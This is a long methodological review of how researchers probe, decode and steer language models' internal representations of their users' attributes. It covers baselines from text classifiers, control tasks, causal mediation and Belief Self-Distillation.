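*N* is the number of answers and *m* is the number of option orders. For gender in the PRISM conversations, *N* was 10 and *m* was 6, so each follow-up request required 60 judgements. Requiring this many judgements is one drawback of the method. Another is that it needs neutral follow-up requests, which limited the PRISM measurements to gender and to the smaller of the two Llama models.

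Holmov and colleagues use labels that are easier to obtain. They ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user, rotate the order of the options, and average the probabilities the model gives each option. Across three models, probes trained on these labels in natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on other natural conversations, while probes trained on explicit cues scored only about 0.4. Some of this advantage must come from training and testing on the same kind of conversation. But the probes trained on natural conversations also transferred better, scoring 0.58 to 0.72 on explicit cues.

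Their labels can be wrong because they depend on the model's answers to direct questions about the user. For example, a model that avoids naming a user's gender but still uses it to recommend clothes would get the wrong label.

### A decoder that answers questions about the user

A linear probe can only report the attribute for which someone trained it. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, proposed training a second language model to answer open-ended questions about the first one's activations. Choi and colleagues adapted the method to beliefs about users. Their decoder is a copy of the model under study with a small LoRA module added, and it works as follows:

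1. The original model processes a conversation, and the researchers save the activations for the user's message.
2. The decoder receives a row of question marks, one for each saved token, followed by a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"
3. The saved activations replace the decoder's own activations at the question marks, so the answer has to come from them.
4. Training adjusts the LoRA module to make the correct answer more probable.

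In one training example, an instruction says that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat per day. The researchers gave the decoder only the activations for the question, because it might have learned to copy the answer from the instruction's activations. The question doesn't indicate how often the user exercises, so that information must have reached the question's activations through attention. This shows that the model carried the fact forward, but not that it inferred anything from it.

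The data covered 80 attributes, and the researchers left six of them, including gender, age group and marital status, out of training for some decoders. On these six, the decoder for Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as, or better than, asking the model an open question. It did worse on country, occupation and religion in a separate set of short self-descriptions, where a user might mention starting every day with kimchi stew.

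PRISM was a harder test because its conversations come from real people who had reported their gender in a survey. The decoder gave the correct gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. If the sample was half men and half women, those scores correspond to skills of only 0.22 and 0.12. The decoder agreed with the model's revealed belief more often, 73% of the time. It also predicted that belief better than a linear probe trained on PRISM participants' true gender, though the probe saw only the last five tokens.

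A decoder that reads the model's beliefs should reproduce the model's mistakes, so closer agreement with the revealed belief than with the truth is encouraging. But the decoder is itself a language model, and the activations for a message contain much of the message's content, so it could be inferring the user's gender independently. It would then tend to make the same mistakes because it is a copy of the original model. A linear probe is too simple to make this inference. One check would be to train a decoder on activations from the first layer, before the model has inferred much, and measure how far its accuracy falls.

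The 73% also applies only to conversations in which two follow-up requests revealed the same gender. In the conversations the researchers excluded, the model may have had no stable belief to read.

Direct questions worked much worse with the larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On participants' true gender in PRISM, the decoder scored 47%, open questions 26% and multiple-choice questions 6%. Nearly all participants were men or women, so always giving the more common answer would score about half, and even the decoder's result is poor. Guessing "man" or "woman" would score far above 6%, so the model probably chose a neutral or non-binary option on almost every multiple-choice question.

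Choi and colleagues suggest that asking a model about its user may become less reliable as models become more capable. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the larger one may have had more training to avoid commenting on a user's gender. Either way, when a model doesn't state an attribute, that is weak evidence that it has no belief about it.

A later variant, Huang, Choi and colleagues' *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), makes it easier to check what the decoder relies on. An encoder first reduces the activations at each token to 16 active "concepts" from a dictionary of 32,768, and the decoder receives only those. When gender and age were left out of its fine-tuning on user attributes, the system still predicted them about as accurately as the original kind of decoder, provided the encoder had trained on enough text. The concepts are sometimes not very informative. In one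 example, where the instruction implied that the user was male and the user asked about hormonal imbalances, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

### Whether the belief changes during a conversation

A user model should retain what the user has said and change when there is good reason. Retention varies between models. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' neutral conversations, probes on Llama still identified the user's stated attributes with over 90% accuracy after six further rounds, while accuracy on age fell to 67% for OLMo 2. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found little decay over five or more turns.

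Stereotypes could override what users said about themselves. When users introduced themselves as white or non-binary and then discussed topics stereotypically associated with another group, the probe for Gemma read the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated one in 24% to 39%. For Llama, the main problem was gender, which the probe got wrong up to 39% of the time. An interest in clothing design is not a good reason to conclude that a man is a woman. Stereotypes affected the models' answers less. Only Gemma became consistently more likely to mention the stereotyped group in reply to indirect requests, and only for gender, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

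A small experiment on Llama 3.2 3B tested how an age probe at layer 20 responds when the user changes mid-conversation. In each synthetic conversation, a user from one age group wrote two messages and a user from another wrote the next three, with four conversations for each of the 12 possible switches. When the first user announced the change, for instance by saying they were handing the computer to a parent, the probe registered the new age group almost immediately. Without an announcement, it took two turns or fewer on average, depending on the new user's age group.

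This looks like quick updating, but the probe may mostly respond to the latest message. The experiment counted the turns until the probe first gave the new age group, but didn't check whether the reading stayed there. A better test would add one misleading message, such as a parent pasting in a child's homework question, and then return to the parent's own writing. If the model combines evidence across messages, the misleading one should shift the probe's reading only a little, and the reading should soon recover.

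An update may also leave the old information in place. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined eight models on dialogues about tasks such as bookings, in which users sometimes change a detail. If a user moves a dinner from seven to eight o'clock, for example, both times can still be read from the model's activations at the words where the user gave them, and both influence what the model does next. The exact values were much harder to read just before the model acted. The study covered task details, but beliefs about a user might work the same way. A probe at the last token could then miss a belief that the model assembles from earlier tokens only when a request makes it relevant.

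None of these experiments covers months of use. The controlled ones run for a handful of turns at most, mostly with small models and invented users. Even the real conversations in PRISM are separate chats, without the notes a commercial assistant would carry from one to the next. After months with the same user, an assistant usually gets its evidence about them from a page of notes, many already summarised and some out of date. Nobody has shown that a probe trained on "I'm a woman, I'm poor" still works on text like that. Donated ChatGPT histories, such as those Dash and colleagues studied, would allow a first test. A researcher could give an open model one person's notes month by month, read its beliefs after each addition, and check them against its answers to follow-up requests.

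## Checking a probe against what the wording gives away

Suppose an assistant's notes include "works nights on a hospital ward", and the user asks how to chart a patient's blood pressure. A probe on the model's activations predicts that the user is a nurse. The probe is probably right, but a program that only counted words such as "ward" and "patient" would be right too. Activations encode the text the model has read, so a probe can usually recover whatever the text states or strongly suggests. A probe is evidence of a user model only if it predicts the attribute better than the wording alone allows.

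### Floor, ceiling and headroom

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg, an independent researcher, proposes comparing every probe score with two others. The *floor* is the best score obtainable from a deliberately simple description of the input, such as word counts. The *ceiling* is the best score obtainable from the full input. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and U is the share of it that the probe recovers:

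U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For a numerical target *T*, such as age in years, the floor and ceiling are shares of variance explained. With *O* for the simple description and *I* for the full input:

floor = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *O*)] / Var(*T*)  ceiling = 1 − E[Var(*T* | *I*)] / Var(*T*)

If word counts determined everyone's age exactly, no unexplained variance would remain and the floor would be 1. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead. U has the same form as the skill score, with a text classifier in place of the blind guess. Despite the floor's name, a probe can score below it when the activations have lost some information about the wording, which makes U negative.

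Headroom can disappear when users spell out the attribute, which raises the floor to the ceiling, or when they reveal almost nothing about it, which lowers the ceiling to the floor. The real conversations in PRISM may reveal too little. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* asked Kimi K2.6, a much stronger model than the ones it probed, to guess the participants' traits. Kimi scored 59% on gender, against 50% for always giving the most common answer, and 51% on age, against 53%. The low probe scores on these conversations may therefore reflect the conversations more than the models.

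Garg shows the same effect in small models trained on a statistical task whose floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the data changed, the probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and U changed little, from 0.78 to 0.82. The lower probe score was therefore not evidence of a worse representation. For the same reason, a lower probe score for new users than for long-standing ones doesn't show that the model represents new users less well.

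### The role-played users again

Garg applied this method to Chen and colleagues' 2024 probes and their role-played conversations. The floor came from a linear classifier that used no language model. Its inputs were counts of words, adjacent word pairs and sequences of two to four characters, with less weight on those that occur in most conversations. Garg had no way to estimate the ceiling, so it was set to 1.

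| Attribute | Most common answer | Floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scored within the floor's interval. Every control probe, which had no added prompt asking about the user, scored below the floor.

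From these rounded figures, U for the gender reading probe is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25, or a quarter of the headroom. The headroom is only eight points, so one extra point of accuracy would raise U by 0.125. If the true floor were 0.89, the bottom of its interval, U would be 0.45, and if it were 0.94, U would be zero. For age, one point of accuracy changes U by about half. Garg therefore relies on the raw scores.

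U is far more stable when the headroom is large. For probes that predict where in the world a named place is, the spelling of the name gives a floor of 0.61, and the probe on the smaller of two Llama 2 models scored 0.88. U stays at about 0.7 across that floor's interval, so spelling cannot explain most of what the probe found.

The clues in the role-played conversations come from the user's side. A classifier that saw only the user's messages did about as well as one that saw everything, scoring 0.91 to 0.98. It had partly learned the style of the model playing the user. When Garg trained it on users played by GPT-3.5 and tested it on users played by Llama 2, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status.

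These results neither prove nor refute the user model. The role-playing models had instructions to reflect the attribute, so a model could produce scores like these whether it had a detailed picture of its user or merely encoded the words. Telling these cases apart requires conversations in which the wording doesn't give the attribute away.

### Floors for an assistant with memory

An assistant with memory receives information about the user from both its notes and the current messages, so a single floor may not show which source explains a probe's success. When there is no obvious baseline, Garg recommends a series of *nested floors*, each adding information to the one before. In one example, a nonlinear probe read the state of each square from a network trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, with an accuracy of 0.89. The probe recovered 72% of the headroom above a floor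 based on the move number and the square's position, but only 45% above a floor that also included who had last placed a disc on the square and when.

For an assistant, the researcher can train one text classifier on the notes, another on the user's messages and a third on both. The table gives invented figures for a probe that predicts with 0.80 accuracy whether users prefer quiet places. The ceiling is set to 1.

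| Information behind the floor | Floor | U |
|---|---|---|
| None (most common answer) | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Notes only | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Messages only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Notes and messages | 0.70 | 0.33 |

The notes and the messages each contain information the other lacks, so the last floor, which uses both, should be the highest. If it isn't, the classifier probably had too little training data. In this example, the probe still recovers a third of the headroom above the highest floor. If the floor from notes alone had been 0.79, the probe might have recovered little more than the notes. All the classifiers must predict the same labels as the probe. This includes cases where the labels are the model's revealed beliefs, because the wording may predict a stereotyped guess better than it predicts the truth.

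The floor also depends on which features the text classifier can use. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a study of unsafe prompts that used the best of four options as its baseline: classifiers trained on single words, on single words plus adjacent pairs, or on sequences of three to five characters, and the prompt's length alone. Length is worth including for assistants too, since the people with the longest notes may differ from other users in age or occupation.

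A more powerful classifier gives a higher floor, but it shouldn't be too powerful. A language model reading the same text could make the inference under investigation, which would raise the floor to the ceiling, so it is more useful for estimating the ceiling. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) ran both a classifier and a language model on the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. The scores below are weighted F1, where 1 is perfect.

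| Attribute | Classifier using simple features | Llama 3.3 70B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Gender | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Age group | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

In these histories, a probe has plenty of room to improve on simple features when predicting country, but almost none when predicting age. The real ceilings may be higher. For example, Llama did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over, and a better reader might. Underestimating the ceiling makes U too high, so it is safer to also report U with the ceiling set to 1.

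### Choosing attributes that the text does not state

The best attribute for a test is one that no single phrase gives away but that a good reader could work out from the text as a whole. The label has to come from outside the text to reflect the truth about the user. Zaman and Garimella took age and country from a survey and gender from the recruitment platform's records. They then used Llama to flag messages in which users declared their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and removed those messages.

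This kind of filter needs to match the attribute being probed, and country was not on the list. The researchers also searched for place names, but they seem to have used the results only to audit what people disclose, so messages mentioning a city may have stayed in. That could explain part of the high score for country.

Strong hints can survive even a good filter. The Brazilian users stood out because they wrote in Portuguese. Llama's explanations of its guesses also relied on stereotypes, such as treating technical questions as a sign of a man, and it misclassified 165 of the 360 women as men. Topics are a particular problem because they differ between groups. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* reports that in PRISM, younger people talked more about job searches and women talked more about recipes and travel. A probe that seems to detect gender may be detecting topics such as recipes,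 so the simple features used to set the floor should include topic.

Matched conversations do not fully solve this problem. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), Yan, Wu and Le compared dialogues containing cues about the user with neutral dialogues. The size of the difference in activations correlated with how strongly the model personalised its answers, at up to 0.87. They attribute this to the cues, but say they cannot separate a cue's demographic content from its topic.

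Researchers who write their own test material have more control. *CUE-Mem* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that process images and sound, includes preferences that never appear in the dialogue. The evidence for them is an object at the edge of a picture or a noise in the background. A language model proposes these hidden preferences first and is then told to avoid them when it writes the openly stated ones, to keep the same preference from appearing in both.

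The same order works for text. In the restaurant example, the researcher would first choose "prefers quiet places" as the hidden attribute, then write notes about earplugs and an abandoned concert without mentioning quiet or restaurants. People or a language model would then try to guess the preference from each note and each message alone, and the researcher would rewrite any that gave it away. The attribute is ready to use when the word-count floor is close to the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, and a reader with all the text does clearly better.

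### Transfer to different wording

A second check is to train a probe on one kind of text and test it on another. Clues in the wording often don't carry over, so a classifier that relies on them should score lower, while a probe that reads something more general should keep working. Garg gives an example from probes that detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. On statements that compared numbers, using phrases like "larger than" and "smaller than", a word-count classifier scored 0.97 to 0.99, so a high probe score was little evidence that the probe read more than the wording. When Garg trained the classifier on those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its score fell to chance, at 0.49. The published probes scored 0.97 on the same transfer.

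Probes for user attributes have done much worse. Holmov and colleagues found that the score in Llama 3.1 fell from 0.99 on explicit cues to 0.43 on natural conversations. In their two other models, it fell from 0.98 to about 0.4, when guessing would give about 0.34. They built the 15,000 explicit examples by putting a cue such as "I don't have much money" in front of an unrelated task.

The near-perfect score is weak evidence of a learned user model, because a classifier that only recognised a handful of sentences could do as well. Each value of an attribute had only four fixed phrasings. The researchers held back some tasks for testing but no phrasings, so the probes had already seen every cue in training.

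The low score is harder to interpret because the probe's target changed along with the wording, from what a user had stated to what the model itself believed. Also, more than half of the corpus that supplied the "natural" conversations consisted of adversarial prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. To isolate the effect of wording, one could elicit the model's beliefs after the explicit cues too and use them as labels throughout.

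Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7, which is more promising, but the low baseline was a probe fitted to random vectors, which scored 0.32. A word-count classifier trained to predict the same beliefs would be harder to beat, and until someone runs one, it is unclear how much of the 0.7 comes from wording.

A harder version of the test uses wording that points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a request calls for, using 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers based on word counts, word sequences or sentence embeddings. A similar test for user models might use a conversation in which a grandmother asks about her grandson's video games. The wording may also mislead the model, so the probe's reading should be compared with the model's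 revealed belief. Including several kinds of cue also makes sense, since Weeber and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from a single one, especially one more explicit than real users tend to give.

### Control tasks with random labels

A probe can also score well by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, where they probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

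A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes looked equally good on the real task, but the network's score said much less about ELMo. (Chen and colleagues' "control probes" are unrelated; they used those for steering.)

The random labels have to be assigned to something that recurs across users, not to individual users, because the test users are new and nothing in training could reveal their labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. The researchers used a model's activations at different positions in a text to predict whether it would succeed, but a probe might have learned only which positions tend to have higher success rates. One control gave each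 position a fixed random label. Another shuffled the real labels among examples at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 of the main probes outperformed their shuffled versions.

With users, topic can replace position. The researcher shuffles the gender labels among people who discuss the same topic, so the share of women among those discussing recipes, for instance, stays the same. A probe that detects only the topic will do about as well with the shuffled labels as with the real ones. If the probe scores clearly better with the real labels, it can distinguish between users who discuss the same topic.

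In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks are a poor comparison for natural language, because the ideal model for a random-label task is a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, and low selectivity may only mean that the activations preserve each word's identity very well.

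High selectivity doesn't replace a floor either. A probe that has learned to associate the word "grandchildren" with older users would score much higher on the real labels than on random ones, but its predictions would still be based on the wording.

### What the activations add to the text

Subtracting the floor (the text classifier's score) from the probe's score can make activations look less informative than they are. Suppose a text classifier gets 80 of 100 users right, a probe on the activations gets 75, and a probe on both the text and the activations gets 90 (invented figures). The subtraction gives −5 because the activations have lost some details that the text classifier could use, even though they contain other information that it missed.

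Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, measure the addition directly:

gain = score(text features and activations) − score(text features and zeros)

The zeros replace the activations so that both probes have inputs of the same size. In the example, the gain is 10 points. The difference mattered in the language model RoBERTa, where information about parts of speech seemed to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information available from the word itself faded, while the information that depended on context remained.

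Garg divides this gain by the headroom. In the example, with a ceiling of 1, the result is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5, whereas the ordinary U is −0.25. With perfect predictors, the ordinary U is never larger than Garg's result, so it is the more conservative measure. The two methods agreed for the Othello network. Adding activations to the record of who placed each disc did not help a linear probe classify squares as black, white or empty (accuracy was 0.768 without them and 0.767 with them). Adding them raised accuracy from 0.808 to 0.989 when the probe predicted whether the disc belonged to the player about to move.

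Conditional probing suits Chen and colleagues' control probes, which scored below the floor but may still add something to it. The floors are already 0.92 to 0.98, though, so even a perfect addition could gain only a few points, and new conversations would help more than a better method.

### Probes that read well from directions the model does not use

A probe that beats the floor still may not have found the numbers the model's answers depend on. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show how a fitting method can go wrong in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They gave Llama 2 7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and fitted probes for the person's birth year to the 4,096 activations at the end of the name. One probe used ordinary least squares, which minimises only the prediction error. Others used ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large weights.

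The activations can be rewritten as uncorrelated directions. With *n* examples, the probe's weight on a direction *v* is then:

*w* = cov(*v*, target) / (var(*v*) + λ/*n*)

Without a penalty, directions in which the activations barely vary get large weights, even if their covariance with the target is pure chance. Suppose the target has a variance of 1 and a useless direction has a variance of 0.01. With 8,000 examples, their chance covariance would typically be about 0.001, which gives the direction a weight of 0.11. A useful direction with a variance of 4 and a covariance of 0.8 gets only 0.20, and there may be thousands of useless directions. With a penalty of λ = 10,000, the useful direction's weight falls to 0.15 and the useless one's to 0.0009.

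To test the probes, the researchers took two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the first person's activation along the probe's direction with the second person's. If the model uses that direction, its prediction of the first person's birth decade should move towards the 1980s. They compared the probes with a direction trained to make such swaps work. The two columns of errors are on different scales.

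| Direction | Error when reading the birth year | Error in the decade after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 |
| Probe with the best penalty for swaps | 0.25 | 7.1 |
| Direction trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 |

The probe that read the birth year best had no useful effect, since the error was 13.7 with or without the swap. Testing on new people would have revealed the problem in this case, because the probe's reading error rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the penalised probe. The same test failed in a small transformer the researchers also studied, where the unpenalised probe read new data about ten times as accurately as the penalised one, yet changing the activations along its directions did almost nothing.

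Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by how well interventions work rather than by the probe's accuracy. Their evidence covers numerical targets in one large language model, and birth year is a fact about a named person, not a belief about the user. Most probes for user attributes are logistic regressions on categories, often with some penalty already, so they may be less affected. A probe for a user's age in years would be closer to the case in the study, and accurate predictions on new users would not be enough to show that the model uses what the probe found.

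## Changing the representation to see whether behaviour follows

The probe that read birth years most accurately from Llama 2 relied on a direction that the model did not use, and a probe for a user's age or income could do the same. To test whether a model uses a representation of its user, researchers keep the text fixed, change the activations and check whether the answers change to match.

### Why readable information can go unused

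Training doesn't force a model to discard information that later steps no longer need. For example, information that a probe reads from the last layer cannot affect the next word unless it is at the last token. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes a similar case in a vision model that counts objects in an image. In the final layers, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the image that contained objects, but changing the activations there no longer affected the answer. The suggested reason is that attention had stopped carrying information from those parts to the token that determines the answer. In the middle layers, the same parts influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them, so a weak probe score doesn't prove that a model doesn't use that information.

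A probe and the model can rely on different things, even within one layer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma 2 9B while the model was instructed to label factual statements falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how much weight the probe gave them, and separately by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

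Tiwari and colleagues then removed features from the activations. Removing 16 features that appeared on both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The gap was narrower when they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, with shared features changing 12% of the answers and probe-only ones 8.5%. The probe-only features therefore had some effect on the model's answers, but a large weight in the probe was a poor guide to a feature's effect.

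### Controls for an edit

The simplest edit adds a direction to the activations:

*h*′ = *h* + α*u*

Here *u* is a direction of length 1, for instance from "younger user" to "older user", and α sets the strength of the push. A strong enough push in any direction disrupts a model, so researchers repeat the test with a random direction of the same length and α. They also check that the answers are still well formed.

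A random direction is a lenient control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.016, so a random push barely changes the representation along any particular direction the model uses. A stricter control is an equally large push along a direction that represents an unrelated attribute.

A good edit should also leave unrelated properties unchanged. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) score edits on *completeness* (whether the intended property changes) and *selectivity* (whether unrelated properties stay the same). For example, if an edit makes the subject of "The key … on the table" plural, the model should continue with "are" instead of "is", and the rest of the sentence should stay the same.

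For a user model, the researcher also needs to check whether an edit changed only what the model represents about the user. Suppose an edit towards "prefers quiet places" makes the assistant recommend quiet restaurants. The edit may have changed the model's belief about the user, or it may have made quietness more prominent in everything the model writes. To test this, the researcher can ask for a restaurant for a colleague who loves loud bars. If the edit makes the assistant suggest quieter places for the colleague too, it has probably changed more than the user model.

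### From cue to representation to answer

Editing a representation can show that it can affect answers. Causal mediation analysis also measures how much of a cue's effect passes through the representation. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied this method to gender bias, treating individual neurons as possible links between a prompt such as "The nurse said that" and the gendered word that follows.

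In the restaurant example, let *n* be the user's notes on other topics and *n*₀ another user's notes. *Z*(*n*) is the representation the model forms from *n*, and *Y* is the percentage of answers that recommend a quiet restaurant, given some notes and some representation. With invented figures:

total effect = *Y*(*n*, *Z*(*n*)) − *Y*(*n*₀, *Z*(*n*₀)) = 75 − 60 = 15

indirect effect = *Y*(*n*₀, *Z*(*n*)) − *Y*(*n*₀, *Z*(*n*₀)) = 71 − 60 = 11

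direct effect = *Y*(*n*, *Z*(*n*₀)) − *Y*(*n*₀, *Z*(*n*₀)) = 65 − 60 = 5

To measure the indirect effect, the researcher gives the model the stranger's notes but inserts the representation saved from a run with the user's notes. To measure the direct effect, which covers every other route, such as copying a word, the researcher gives the model the user's notes and inserts the representation from a run with the stranger's. In this example, most of the effect goes through the representation. The two effects add up to 16 instead of 15 because the routes can overlap.

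In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues first used linear probes to measure how the attributes of role-played users changed the model's representation. They then moved the activations along each probe's direction and measured how the answers to 120 requests changed. The edits had the same effect as putting the information about the user into the text. As they gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the price of the items the model suggested also changed gradually, which is harder to attribute to damage from the edits than a single jump would be.

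The second step gives stronger evidence than the first, in which the probes may have detected only the wording of the role-played conversations. *How High Is 0.6?* found this problem in the group's earlier data. Neither step measures how much of a cue's normal effect passes through the representation. Measuring that requires keeping the cue in the text while undoing its effect on the activations.

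*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* comes closer to this test. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between dialogues with and without a demographic cue, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, to get a direction *v* of length 1. They then reduced the activations along it while the model recommended five films:

*h*′ = *h* − α(*v*·*h*)*v*

Steering Qwen3 8B against the race direction lowered the share of films associated with the cued race by 13 percentage points in dialogues that also had age cues, and by 9 points in those that also had gender cues. Using a random direction instead changed the share by 0.1 points. These results are for α = 5, which turns the component along *v* into −4 times its original value, whereas α = 1 removes it. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can control the recommendations, but reversing and enlarging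 the component is not the same as blocking the cue's effect.

The edits did not always affect only the attribute they targeted. In Mistral 7B, suppressing the gender direction cut the share of gender-associated films by 17 points and barely changed the share of race-associated ones. In Qwen3 8B, an edit meant for race cut the share of race-associated films by 13 points, but also cut the share of age-associated films by 10. The researchers don't claim that the models had inferred anyone's identity.

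### Belief Self-Distillation

Holmov and colleagues developed Belief Self-Distillation, a method that learns how to read and change a user representation at the same time. It uses two copies of the same frozen model, a "teacher" that sees the conversation and a "student" that doesn't.

1. The researchers ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user after a conversation *c*. For each attribute *a*, such as income, this gives a set of probabilities *bₐ*(*c*), one for each possible value.
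2. The teacher reads the conversation without the questions. A trained matrix *A* compresses the 4,096 activations at its last token, *h*_T, into 128 numbers: *v*(*c*) = *A* *h*_T(*c*).
3. The student receives only a question about the user. A second trained matrix, *B*, adds the compressed information to its activations: *h*′_S = *h*_S + *B* *v*(*c*).
4. The student answers with probabilities *b̂ₐ*(*c*). Training adjusts *A* and *B*, but not the model, to reduce the average difference between these and the original answers:

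loss = average over *c* and *a* of Σₖ *bₐₖ* log(*bₐₖ* / *b̂ₐₖ*)

The sum runs over the possible values *k* of the attribute and is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The student never receives the conversation, so anything it learns about that particular user must come from the 128 numbers.

To change a belief, the researchers averaged *v* over conversations in which the model took the user to be, for example, a man, and over those in which it took the user to be a woman. They scaled the difference between the averages, Δ*v*, to length 1 and added it to the activations: *h*′ = *h* + α*B*Δ*v*. They tested 86 such changes across 13 attributes, with 50 examples each, and counted how often the model's multiple-choice answer flipped. Ordinary steering used the difference between the average raw activations, without *A* and *B*.

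| Model | Learned user vector | Ordinary steering | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

All three methods could use the same range of strengths, and the table gives the best result for each. The researchers rejected any strength at which more than 15% of the examples no longer produced a readable answer. The learned vector did best in every model, though Llama's margin was unusually large. A random push also flipped Qwen's answers 27% of the time, so a flip rate means little without a control.

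The matrix *B* matters as well as the direction in the 128-number space. With *A* and Δ*v* unchanged, the trained *B* did better than a random matrix of the same kind for 85 of the 86 changes in Llama, 62 in Qwen and 71 in OLMo.

In Llama, the edits also changed an average of 37% of the answers about the 12 attributes they did not target, almost three times the rate at which random pushes changed the attribute being tested. Treating 78% as completeness and 63% as selectivity gives a harmonic mean of 0.70, a rough equivalent of the combined score that Khorasani and colleagues use.

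Part of the 37% may be legitimate. Someone who learns that a user is wealthy may reasonably revise a guess about education, and such coherent changes are one sign of a user model. The directions for intent, trust, error tolerance and interaction style also nearly coincide, but that overlap can't explain the whole figure. Even if editing one of the four always changed the other three, that would be 3 of 12 attributes, or 25%, and only for edits to those four. One way to separate coherent revisions from unintended side effects would be to state the new attribute in the conversation and see which other answers change. An edit to the user model should change much the same answers.

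### What the flip rates leave open

The learned vector was trained to reproduce answers to multiple-choice questions, and the flip rates measure answers to similar questions. This gives it an advantage over ordinary steering, which had no such training. A high flip rate may partly mean that the method has learned to push the model towards certain questionnaire answers. It doesn't show that the same vector guides the model's response when someone asks for a restaurant recommendation.

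The vector may carry evidence from which the student forms a belief about the user, rather than a belief the teacher had already formed. If the 128 numbers encode that the conversation was about hearing aids and grandchildren, the student can infer the user's age when it reads the question. The teacher would then have passed on something closer to notes than to a user model. A researcher could check this by training the same system on activations from a very early layer, where the model has done little processing. If the student did equally well, the vector would probably be carrying the raw evidence.

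Some evidence comes from outside the questionnaires. Editing the vector changed the main character of a story and a film recommendation, but these are single examples, and a direction for "female" in general might change a character's gender without affecting what the model believes about its user. Holmov and colleagues also found that changing the intent Llama attributed to its user affected how often it refused requests. To extend this to attributes such as income or age, researchers could score the beliefs about the user revealed in the model's responses after each edit, using open requests not used in training.

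The method learns from natural conversations, where probes trained on explicit cues did poorly. However, it covers only the 13 attributes the researchers asked about, at a single layer in three models of similar size.

### A decoder that reads well can still steer badly

Choi and colleagues tested whether editing Llama 3.1 8B's activations changed the beliefs about the user revealed in its output. They steered the model with a decoder that answers questions about its activations. For example, to change the model's assumption that a user is Swiss to Lebanese, they had GPT-5.1 write ten questions whose answers assume Lebanon. They then adjusted the activations for the user's message in 20 small steps so that the decoder became more likely to give those answers, and put the altered activations back into the original model. For gender, they measured the probability the model gave the target value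 in an information box about the user. For country, occupation and religion, they had a judge read the model's freely generated answers.

Researchers compared a decoder that read one middle layer with one that read every layer. Both read user attributes about equally well. Steering with the single-layer decoder changed its own reading to the target but changed the model's behaviour much less. Steering with the all-layer decoder changed both for most of the attribute values tested. The all-layer decoder's reading followed the model's behaviour closely for gender and less closely for the other attributes.

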